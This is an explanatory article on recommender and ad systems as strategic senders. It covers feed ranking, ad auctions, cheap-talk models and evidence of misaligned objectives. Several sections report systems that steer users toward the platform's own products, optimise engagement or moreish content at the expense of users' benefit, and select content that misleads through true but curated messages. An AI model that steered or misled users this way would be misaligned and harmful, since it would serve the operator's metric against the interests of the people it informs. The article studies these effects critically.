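# Recommender and advertising systems as strategic senders: misaligned objectives, persuasion models and the question of deception

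## How a feed, a ranking or an advertisement acts as a message

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large stock and orders them for a particular user. It produces the feed on a social network, the suggested products in an online shop and the queue of videos on a streaming site. Advertising systems do much the same with paid items. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that recommenders generate profit by increasing engagement, meaning measured use such as views, likes, shares and purchases.

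Users also learn from what these systems show them. Someone who finds a hotel at the top of a list will usually assume it has some merit. Economists' standard models of such situations have a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who acts on what the sender shows. With a feed or an advertisement, the user is the receiver. Identifying the sender is harder, and it helps to know first how the systems work.

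### From candidate posts to a ranked list

X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of the code behind its "For You" feed. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version from the finished timeline back to its inputs. When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. A newer release, published in May (X, 2026), describes how the software searches strangers' posts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely.

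This first cut is crude because it has to be fast, since the models that do the final ranking are too slow to run on everything. At LinkedIn, an early layer passes a few hundred candidates to the main ranker (Gupta, 2026, *Connected Content Retriever*). Meta narrows tens of millions of candidate advertisements to a few thousand at the same stage (Meta, 2024).

Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each survivor, a model estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways. The 2026 release from X lists fifteen responses, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. The main evidence for these estimates is what the user has liked, replied to and shared before. A simple formula turns the estimates into one number:

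Score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Each predicted probability counts in proportion to its weight, and unwelcome responses such as blocking or reporting carry negative weights.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2%, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. B ranks above A, although the user is less likely to like it and more likely to report it. If a reply counted only 1, A would score 0.06 and B −0.03, so A would rank above B with the same posts and the same user.

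Outsiders cannot see the weights X uses. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 of them in the 2025 code, but all had a default value of zero because X sets the live values elsewhere. They also cite the researcher Solomon Messing, who read a companion repository in 2023 and found that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author counted 150 times as much. The released code does not show whether similar ratios still apply.

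The software then adjusts some of the scores. With the default settings of the 2025 code, a reply by somebody the user does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its score (a factor of 0.75 for being a reply, and another 0.75 for coming from a stranger). The software then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and inserts advertisements between them. The score also affects how many people see a post. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation modelled on X's ranker, assumes that exposure is proportional to score, so a post with twice the median score gets twice the median post's exposures, up to a cap of 50,000.

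The system logs what users do with the list it shows them, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model. De Pasquale and colleagues point out two distortions in this data. Users can only respond to what they have seen, so a missing click may mean lack of interest or lack of exposure. Items near the top also get more attention whatever their merit. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, reports that the rate of likes and reposts depended heavily on how high a post had appeared. Where a system ranks by predicted interest, some of that difference will come from better matches being placed higher, and the log alone does not separate this from the effect of position.

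Retraining makes the predictions more accurate, while the weights determine which predicted responses the system rewards. Companies tend to judge the result by engagement or sales. Gupta reports that a new ranking stage in LinkedIn's feed increased time spent on content by 2.5%. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) presents extra conversions (users doing what the advertiser hoped for, such as buying) as the main result of a model that processes thousands of past clicks, views and purchases per user. Together with other model changes, it increased conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

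### How an advertisement wins its place

Advertisements reach the screen through an auction, which software runs afresh each time somebody searches or opens a page with advertising space. An advertiser states a bid, for instance the most it will pay for a click. The highest bid does not automatically win, because a platform that charges per click earns nothing from an advertisement nobody clicks. Shopping sites therefore commonly rank advertisements by the expected revenue from one showing. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) defines this as the probability of the action that earns money, a click or a sale, times the revenue from that action. LinkedIn's version, in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), scales the figure to a thousand showings:

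eCPM = bid per click × click-through rate × 1000

The click-through rate is the predicted probability of a click, and eCPM ("effective cost per mille") is the expected revenue per thousand showings. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and the system predicts that 1% of viewers will click. The eCPM is $20. If a rival bids $1 per click but the system predicts that 3% will click, the rival's eCPM is $30 and it wins. How much it pays depends on the auction's rules. Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt (2026) note in *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* that search advertising typically uses a "generalized second-price" auction. In the usual form of that auction, a winner pays the least that would have kept its place, which here is about 67 cents a click.

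Platforms often bring in quality as well, though the word covers different things. For a LinkedIn campaign that aims at clicks, quality can simply be the predicted click-through rate. Google's *About Ad Rank* describes a broader mix: the usefulness and relevance of the advertisement and of the page behind it, how easily visitors find their way around that page, and the context of the search. Google also sets minimum scores. In its simplified example, seven advertisers have scores between 80 and −35. If an advertisement needs 0 to appear at all and 40 to appear above the search results, two appear on top, two further down and three nowhere. Google tells advertisers that relevant advertisements can win a higher position at a lower price, even against higher bids. (The 1-to-10 "Quality Score" that advertisers see in their accounts is something else. According to Google's *About Quality Score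 for search campaigns*, it is a diagnostic tool and does not enter the auction.)

The top advertisement on a search page may be there because it fits the search unusually well or because the advertiser bid a lot, and a person looking at the page can't tell which from its position.

### The sender-receiver game

Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, model a shop's recommendations in the form that economists use. The state is a fact about the products, such as which one is the bargain. The retailer and the consumer start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is, but only the retailer observes the actual state. The retailer then sends a message, and the consumer chooses a product, which is the action. Each side's payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for it, depends on the action and the state. The recommendation policy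 is a rule that gives π(m | θ), the probability of sending message m when the state is θ.

In the paper's example, three products look alike to the consumer. One is worth 1 to the retailer and 0 to the consumer, another is worth 0 to the retailer and 1 to the consumer, and the third is worth nothing to either. If the retailer reveals which is which, the consumer takes the one that is good for her and the retailer gets 0. If the retailer instead always recommends the product that is good for itself, a consumer who knows this will avoid that product and choose between the other two. Under a different policy, the same recommendation would have been good advice. In these models, a message is only evidence of the states in which the sender tends to send it, so a receiver who is wrong about the sender's policy will misread it.

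### What the message is, when every item is true

In a feed, the message is anything the system shows that can change what the user believes. It includes the choice of items, their order, any label or score attached to them, and any text the system adds. A label can look much the same after the policy behind it changes. The blue checkmark on Twitter once marked accounts that the company had verified as authentic and notable, but on X, as Bekavac and Mayer recount, users can buy it with a Premium subscription. Someone who still reads it the old way draws the wrong conclusion about the account.

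Selection can have the same effect without any label. Suppose a shop page has room for three customer reviews, all of them genuine. Product A has nine good reviews and one bad one, and product B has five of each. If the shop drew three reviews at random, A's page would show three good ones 70% of the time and B's page only about 8% of the time. Three good reviews would then be strong evidence that a product resembles A. But if the shop always picks favourable reviews, both pages show three good ones, and a careful reader learns nothing from them about which kind of product she has found. A naive receiver, who takes messages at face value without allowing for the sender's objective, will still read them as praise from typical customers and end up with a false belief, even though every statement she read was true.

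Selection can also serve the user well. When a shop with a million products leaves out all but the five best suited to a customer, it gives her information she could hardly have gathered herself.

A high place in a feed falls somewhere between these cases. Strictly, it is evidence that a model predicted the responses its operator weights heavily, but many users will take it to mean that the post is worth their time. The difference between these two readings depends on how well the system's objective matches the user's interest.

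### Who is the sender?

In the game, a single party knows the state, chooses the message and gains from the receiver's action, but on a real platform several parties divide these roles.

The firm is the obvious candidate for the sender. It sets the weights, runs the auction and collects the revenue, and Gradwohl and colleagues treat the retailer as the sender. But no employee knows whether a particular post suits a particular user, and hardly any will ever see the list that user receives.

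The second candidate for the sender is the trained system, because it holds whatever knowledge exists about each user. This knowledge takes the form of estimates, from which the system computes each list. De Pasquale and colleagues treat the recommender as an intermediary between content creators and consumers, which suggests it is closer to a channel than a sender. Whether such a system can have intentions is a separate dispute.

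The advertiser or creator made the content that appears, usually knows the product best, and profits when people respond. Creators also move toward formats and topics known to draw engagement. But advertisers and creators often do not know who is looking. In the auctions that Tunuguntla and colleagues study, only the publisher observes which audience segment a viewer belongs to, and advertisers know just how common each segment is.

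Economic models usually treat the firm and its system as a single player, "the platform". This does little harm when predicting what users will come to believe, but it matters much more when determining who deceived them.

### One item, one user and an honest platform

A small numerical example lets us compare policies. A platform can recommend an item to a user or stay silent. Both know that the item suits the user with probability 0.3. We assume that only the platform knows whether it suits this particular user, though real systems can only estimate this. If the user follows a recommendation, she gains 1 when the item suits her and loses 1, in time or money, when it does not. If she ignores it, she gains 0. The platform earns 1 whenever she follows the recommendation, whether or not the item suits her, and nothing otherwise.

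| State | Probability | User follows | User ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item suits the user | 0.3 | User +1, platform 1 | User 0, platform 0 |
| Item does not suit the user | 0.7 | User −1, platform 1 | User 0, platform 0 |

Under an honest policy the platform recommends the item exactly when it suits the user. She can then rely on every recommendation, so she follows each one she gets, which happens 30% of the time. Her average payoff is

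0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and no policy can give her more, because she already gets every item that suits her and none that does not. The platform's average payoff is 0.3 as well. In the remaining 70% of cases it stays silent and earns nothing.

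## When the system's objective differs from the user's interest

The honest platform gives up income in the 70% of cases where the item does not suit the user. If it recommended the item and she followed the recommendation, the platform would earn 1 and she would lose 1. Their interests conflict in exactly these cases.

To state this precisely, write U for the user's payoff and V for the payoff under the system's objective. The two are misaligned if there is at least one pair of outcomes, x and y, for which

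U(x) > U(y) and V(x) < V(y)

In the example, the item does not suit the user in either outcome. She ignores it in x and follows the recommendation in y. The user prefers x (a payoff of 0 rather than −1) and the platform prefers y (1 rather than 0). Only the order of these preferences matters, so a platform that earned $5 whenever the user gained 1, and lost $5 whenever she lost 1, would make money from her and still share her ranking.

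Real systems choose under uncertainty, so a platform's interests can conflict with a user's even when both rank the certain outcomes the same way. Suppose the platform earns 1 when the user follows a recommendation that suits her and loses 0.1, in refunds and complaints, when she follows one that doesn't. The user gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, and both get 0 if she ignores the recommendation. If the platform knows only that an item has a 30% chance of suiting her, a recommendation she follows is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.23 to the platform and 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 to her. A small penalty for bad recommendations therefore leaves most of the conflict in place.

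### Misalignment and error

A system can make bad recommendations even when it has the same goal as the user. In *The paradox of platform recommendations*, Pires and colleagues (2025) note that the data behind recommenders is typically incomplete, selective and uneven. Besides the exposure effects already described, this leads to popularity bias, where the system disproportionately recommends items that are already popular. For example, a public library's software may aim only to recommend books people will enjoy, but still recommend bestsellers to a reader of obscure poetry because bestsellers fill its loan records.

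Better data would help the library, but it would not resolve the conflict in the example, where the platform already knows for certain whether the item suits the user and still gains if she follows a bad recommendation. This kind of misalignment has several sources, some of which have little to do with greed.

### Commissions, royalties and the platform's own products

The simplest source is that a firm earns more from some items than from others. Amazon sells goods itself and also hosts outside sellers, who pay it a commission of around 15%. Chen and Tsai (2021), in *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, give an example with two products that each carry a margin of $10. Amazon and outside sellers both offer product 1, and Amazon collects about 70% of the margin on average. Only outside sellers offer product 2, so Amazon collects 15%. If a shopper would buy product 1 with a probability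 of 5% and product 2 with a probability of 20%, the two recommendations are worth

Product 1: 0.05 × 0.70 × $10 = $0.35
Product 2: 0.20 × 0.15 × $10 = $0.30

A recommender that maximises profit shows product 1, although the shopper is four times as likely to want product 2. Chen and Tsai point out that including profit in the objective in some form is enough to make a recommender favour the firm's own goods, even if nobody at the firm decided that it should. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that earns a fee on the products it names.

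Chen and Tsai then looked for this pattern in Amazon's "Frequently Bought Together" box, which suggests up to two companions for the product on the page. They recorded the suggestions for 6.7 million products five times between December 2019 and February 2020. At a given price and popularity, products that Amazon sold were 23.6% more likely to receive a recommendation. Because those products might simply make better companions, the researchers also examined periods when Amazon ran out of stock while outside sellers still offered the identical product on the same page. The probability that the box recommended the product fell by 8 percentage points during these periods. A 20% change in price or popularity moved the probability by only 0.3 points, and the arrival or departure of outside sellers made no significant difference. The journal version, Chen and Tsai (2024), reports the same drop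 when Amazon ran out of stock.

The researchers measured all this from outside and did not see Amazon's objective. Amazon might have an innocent reason to stop recommending a product it can no longer ship itself, such as slower delivery. That explanation is less likely because Amazon's own products also did better than those that outside sellers deliver through Amazon's warehouses, where shipping and service are similar. Recommendations for Amazon's products were also less effective at producing sales, as one would expect if some of them had displaced a better match.

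*What's in the Box?* compares Amazon's US and Canadian sites. On the US site, a box headed "Similar item to consider" frequently shows alternatives to products from the house brand, Amazon Basics. The Canadian site systematically suppresses these alternatives. Rival products that appeared in the box in the United States but not in Canada lost 11% of their sales volume. This is a loss to sellers, but the loss to shoppers depends on how much better the missing product would have been for them, which sales figures do not show.

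A platform's costs can bias its recommendations, just as its income can. Gambato and Sandrini (2024), in *Not as Good as it Used to Be*, model a music service that charges a flat subscription and pays two labels according to how much of their music people hear. If the labels are equally good, the service has no reason to steer listeners away from their preferred mix. If one label is better, that label charges more, and the service shifts each listener toward the cheaper one. Listeners can leave, which limits the shift. When the gap in quality is large, the service shifts the mix until each subscriber is indifferent between staying and leaving. Gambato and Sandrini also cite a real example, Spotify's Discovery Mode, in which an artist or label opts a song in and Spotify takes a commission on its streams in the parts of the service where the mode is active.

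A platform's incentive to steer users depends heavily on its contracts with content providers. Netflix licenses outside content for fixed fees, so it pays no more in royalties when subscribers watch an extra hour of an outside series. Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, show that such a platform has no incentive to steer its subscribers in a single period, but does have one over two periods. If it recommends its own shows too often, more subscribers conclude that those shows suit them, and the platform can then bargain harder with the outside provider because it is better able to do without that provider's content. The platform also wants subscribers to expect a lot from the whole catalogue, and it can raise their expectations by recommending whichever content is better on average. If that content belongs to the outside provider and the platform has a strong bargaining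 position, it will over-recommend the provider's content instead of its own.

Drugov and Jeon remark that this pull toward the generally better content resembles popularity bias. If an auditor finds that a system recommends too many hits, the cause may therefore be poor data or a commercial motive.

None of these results implies that people would be better off without recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations, and Competition*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues find that recommenders can concentrate markets, raise prices and let platforms tilt results in their own favour, but can also match consumers with products better and reduce how much they have to search.

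### Clicks as a stand-in for value

Even a firm that only wants to satisfy its users can end up with a misaligned system, because it cannot observe satisfaction. It observes clicks, shares and time spent, and tunes the system to those. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) gives the example of Twitter, whose ranking counted retweets with and without a comment equally. People often add a comment because a post has offended them, so offensive posts could earn the same credit as good ones.

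Misaligned objectives differ from prediction error, because a system may predict clicks perfectly even when clicks are a poor guide to what the user values. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the misalignment consistently favours quick, emotional reactions. These are more frequent and more uniform than considered judgements, and therefore easier to predict, so a system trained on behaviour learns them best. The paper proposes a framework and a research agenda but does not test this claim directly.

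Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) come closer to a test in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected, for each user, the top ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which the researchers call a stated preference.

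The table shows the differences between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Tweet shows hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
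| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows bear most directly on misalignment. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, so engagement was not a bad guide. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, showed that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site. Measuring only time spent would therefore have missed their preference about political tweets.

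Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide. When the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, but partisanship fell mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side. The audit captured each feed at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

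Evidence on lasting effects is weaker still. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and others measured users' hostility toward political opponents between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm. A feed can apparently select angrier posts without measurably changing what its readers think of their opponents. Milli and colleagues also cite research on YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through outside links and their own subscriptions, though many had suspected that the recommender led them there.

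### When the user disagrees with herself

Milli and colleagues compared what people did with what they said they wanted. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model why the two differ. They compare the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who assumes the guest is enjoying them will refill the bowl, while the guest may be hoping that somebody moves it out of reach. Like a well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims only to make the user happy and has no profit motive, but it judges her happiness by how long she stays.

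The user has an impulsive side ("system 1") and a reflective side ("system 2"), and she views items one after another. Three quantities describe the content:

- **Value, v:** what an item is worth on average to her reflective side while she is still interested. Each item also costs her W, the worth of whatever else she could be doing.
- **Span, q:** the probability, after each item, that her reflective side still wants more.
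- **Moreishness, p:** the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one without thinking about it.

A session then falls into two phases. While her reflective side is interested she gains v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she gets nothing from the content, but her impulsive side keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases together gives

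Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Before opening the app, her reflective side works out the expected benefit, and if it is negative she stays away.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, so that she has four worthwhile items on average, and the platform tries increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness p | Expected session length (items) | User's expected benefit |
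|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement doubles between the first row and the fourth, while her benefit falls from 4 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. One step further, she quits altogether, which to the platform looks like the sudden loss of a loyal user.

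The platform cannot see the right-hand column. Suppose it had raised the span to 0.8 instead and left moreishness at zero. The average session would again be five items long, as in the second row, but her benefit would be 5 rather than 3. Session length alone does not distinguish the two changes. (A platform can also lengthen visits by releasing information slowly, which needs no impulsive side in the user.)

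More moreish content can sometimes be better for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as a gripping series might. If v = 2 + p in the example, her benefit rises from 4 at p = 0 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5. A platform that maximises engagement would raise p to about 0.88, where sessions last about 11.5 items and her benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a fair guide to her benefit up to p = 0.5, but a bad one beyond that.

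### Do people return because they benefit?

Nobody forces users to come back, and the model reflects this, since the user visits only when she expects to lose nothing by it. Her regular visits are therefore evidence against the claim that the platform leaves her worse off than if she had never opened it. But they show little about how much of the possible benefit she is getting, because in the example she returns just as reliably when the benefit is 0 as when it is 4.

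Even the guarantee against loss depends on her predicting her own weakness correctly. If she believed that p was 0.5 when it was really 0.9, she would open the app expecting a benefit of 3 and get −5. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. Those results are hard to reconcile with large benefits for everyone who keeps returning.

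A deeper objection is that the model treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones and the impulsive side as an obstacle. Someone who enjoys spending an hour watching videos aimlessly might reject that description.

This disagreement affects how one reads a large field experiment analysed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). In the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users, and removed the bonus for each user once they had received a clip. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

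Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for several weeks after the bonus ended. Since the clips no longer had the bonus, Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to what the recommender had learned. Before the campaign, it had shown some users little celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it. The reminders not to stay up late supplied that data to a system that the platform judges mainly by how much people use it. Users responded to the celebrities, and the system treated the responses as a sign of interest and recommended more celebrity content.

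Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as better matching, in which the system found a demand it had been failing to serve. They may be right, but the evidence for that demand is that people watched more, which the model of Kleinberg and colleagues also predicts when content becomes more moreish. The usage figures cannot show whether these viewers were glad the next morning that they had watched more. They do show that the recommender's objective prevailed over the platform's stated aim for the campaign, which was to reduce late-night use.

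### Creators who adapt to the metric

People produce posts and videos with the ranking in mind, but the discussion so far has treated the supply as fixed. Milli and colleagues caution that neither their audit nor the Facebook and Instagram experiment captures how ranking changes what people produce.

Immorlica and colleagues model it as a contest. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, which is expensive and which users like, and how far to use "gaming tricks" such as clickbait headlines, which are cheap and which users dislike. Both increase engagement. The platform shows the user whichever item has the highest engagement among those she would still accept, and the creator of that item earns 1. In a simple version of the model,

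User's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

Engagement = quality + tricks

where t is her tolerance for tricks and α is what she gets from content that took no effort at all.

Suppose that t and α both equal 1 and that tricks are free. A creator who invests nothing in quality can add one unit of tricks before the user leaves, which gives an engagement of 1. A rival with a quality of 0.5 can add 1.5 units, reach an engagement of 2 and win. The user's benefit is zero in either case, because each creator adds as many tricks as the user will tolerate. If the platform instead picked items at random, neither quality nor tricks would improve a creator's chances, so creators would supply neither and the user's benefit would be 1.

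Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random selection when all users have the same tolerance and effortless content has some positive value. The result depends on users being alike, because engagement ranking can beat random selection in a watch-time version of the model with two types of user whose tolerances are not too far apart.

Ranking by engagement can also hurt the platform. If users differ widely in their tolerance, each creator aims at a narrow group and has little reason to invest. In that case, ranking by quality would produce more engagement. Platforms often cannot observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that even a noisy quality ranking, based on occasional user feedback, might be worth trying.

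In the simple version of the model with identical users, making tricks harder surprisingly lowers the average quality of what users consume, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Publishing the ranking formula makes tricks easier, so it could raise quality. Higher quality does not necessarily help users, though. When tricks take no effort, as in the example, creators offset all of the added quality with more tricks.

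The model predicts that quality and tricks will rise together, and Immorlica and colleagues tested this with Twitter survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected. They measured tricks by the anger readers perceived in a tweet and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was indistinguishable from zero. Likes are also an awkward measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. The data fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that anger attracts likes directly.

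## Recommendations that bind the platform to nothing: cheap talk

A shopper who knows that a site earns more on its own products has reason to discount its recommendations. How much she should discount them depends on whether anything makes the site tell the truth. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs the sender nothing and commits the sender to nothing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts this with signalling, in which a message is costly and therefore credible. A long warranty is expensive for a firm whose products break, but a site can label any product "recommended for you" at the same cost.

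In a cheap-talk model, the platform sees the state and then sends whichever message benefits it most. The user cannot inspect the platform's policy, so she has to infer it from the platform's incentives. An equilibrium is a policy for the platform and a way of responding for the user such that neither can gain by changing only their own part.

### Why honesty breaks down

In the running example, an item suits the user with probability 0.3, and honest recommendations give each side an average payoff of 0.3. Suppose she trusts them. The platform then gains by recommending unsuitable items too, so it recommends everything, and a recommendation tells her nothing she did not already know. Following one gives her

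0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

so she ignores them all, and both sides get 0.

A richer vocabulary does not make the recommendations credible. Suppose the platform can choose between "recommended" and "highly recommended". If the user followed one more often than the other, the platform would always send that one, so in equilibrium she must respond to both in the same way. She would be willing to follow both only if each left at least a 50% chance that the item suits her, but the average chance is only 30%, so she ignores both. Economists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. As Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Bargaining*, the receiver can always ignore the sender.

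This leaves both sides worse off. The platform would gladly promise to be honest, but that promise would also be cheap talk unless something made it binding.

Even a small shared interest can restore trust. If the platform gains 1 from a bad recommendation, but refunds and complaints turn that gain into a net loss of only 0.1, it prefers to stay silent when an item doesn't suit the user. She can then believe what it recommends. This works only if the platform knows for certain which items suit her. If it only has estimates, the two still disagree about how likely an item must be to suit her before the platform should recommend it.

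### Partial conflict

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model disagreements of this kind, where the sender wants to exaggerate but only up to a point. In the standard version of their model, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Here it can stand for how well a film suits the user. She sees the platform's message and chooses y, the amount of attention to give the film. The payoffs are

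User: −(y − θ)²

Platform: −(y − θ − b)²

The user wants her attention to match the film's merit. The platform wants it to exceed that merit by an amount b, which economists call the sender's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between her attention and the level that side wants.

No exact score can survive a positive bias. If b is 0.05 and the user believes the score, the platform will print 0.65 for a film whose true match is 0.60. Once she learns to subtract 0.05, it will print 0.70. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist. The theorem is correct, and they supplied a valid proof.)

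To find the intervals, call the cut-points t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. A user who learns only that θ lies between two neighbouring cut-points does best to choose the midpoint. At a cut-point, the platform must be indifferent between the grades on either side, since otherwise it would relabel the films close to the boundary. Its ideal response there, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

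tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The extra length deters the platform from exaggerating, because it makes the response to the higher grade larger than the platform wants.

If the first interval has length ℓ, the N intervals together have length Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N grades are possible only if

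2N(N − 1)b < 1

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) calculates how small the bias must be for a recommendation to have a given number of grades. Two grades require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12 and four a bias below 1/24. Above 1/4, only babbling is possible.

### A match score with three grades

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so three is the most the platform can sustain. A formula in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) gives the cut-points directly:

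tᵢ = i/N + 2b × i(i − N)

For N = 3 they are about 0.13 and 0.47.

| Grade | True match | Length of interval | User's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

If a film's true match is 0.45, the platform would like a response of 0.50. Calling the film "medium" produces a response of 0.30, which is 0.20 too low, while calling it "high" produces 0.73, which is 0.23 too high. The platform therefore chooses "medium", the correct grade, without any outside pressure.

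More than half of all films receive the top grade. The platform could print "93% match" beside some of them and "71% match" beside others, but if users acted on the difference, it would have a reason to misuse the numbers. Even a bias of 0.01 allows at most seven grades, and a scale of one hundred would need a bias below about 0.00005. The platform could call the three grades "good", "great" and "perfect" without changing what users learn, provided they knew how it used the labels.

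The three grades still help a great deal, reducing the user's average squared error from 0.083, when she learns nothing, to 0.016. Exact scores would reduce it to zero and would also cut the platform's average loss from 0.018 to 0.0025. So the platform's temptation to exaggerate hurts the platform too, as in the simpler example.

At this bias, there is also an equilibrium with two grades and a babbling equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further conditions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most grades if they compare them before the sender learns the state. If they coordinate on it, the receiver does better the closer their preferences are, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) shows that, in broader settings, computing a good equilibrium is intractable in general but manageable when the receiver has only two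 possible actions or there are few states.

A less reliable channel can improve communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds a small chance that the receiver gets a random message instead of the one sent. For almost every level of bias, the right small amount of noise improves the outcome. In the paper's construction, most of the random messages look like the lowest grade. A user would then rate low-graded items a little higher, because some of them got that grade by accident, and the platform would have less reason to exaggerate.

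### When the platform sells its own product

In the running example, the platform earns nothing when it makes no recommendation. By contrast, a shop that sells its own products alongside those of outside sellers collects a commission when it recommends someone else's. In *A Simple Economics of Platform Self-Preferencing*, Kim and Kim (2025) treat such a shop's recommendations as cheap talk and find an equilibrium between honesty and babbling, in which the platform sometimes recommends its own product when it should not and the consumer sometimes leaves instead of following the recommendation.

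Some invented numbers show how this can be stable. Suppose the shop's own product suits the shopper half the time and the outside product suits her the other half. She gains 1 from the right product, loses 2 from the wrong one and gets 0 if she leaves. The shop earns 3 on its own product and 1 on the outside one. In equilibrium:

- The shop recommends its own product whenever that product suits her, and also in half of the cases where the outside product would suit her.
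- She always follows a recommendation of the outside product. When the shop recommends its own, she buys it one time in three and otherwise leaves.

Two-thirds of the recommendations for the shop's own product are sound, so following one gives the shopper ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0, the same as leaving. The shop earns 1 from recommending the outside product and ⅓ × 3 = 1 from recommending its own. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy. On average the shopper gets 0.25 and the shop gets 1. Without any information, she would leave and both would get 0. Kim and Kim likewise find that both sides do better than in an uninformative equilibrium.

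They also find that the option to leave is essential. In the example, if a sceptical shopper bought the outside product instead of leaving, the shop would still collect its commission of 1. It would lose nothing by recommending its own product every time, so its recommendations would again be worthless. The option to leave therefore restrains a platform only when the user takes her business elsewhere, which is harder when one company runs most of the market.

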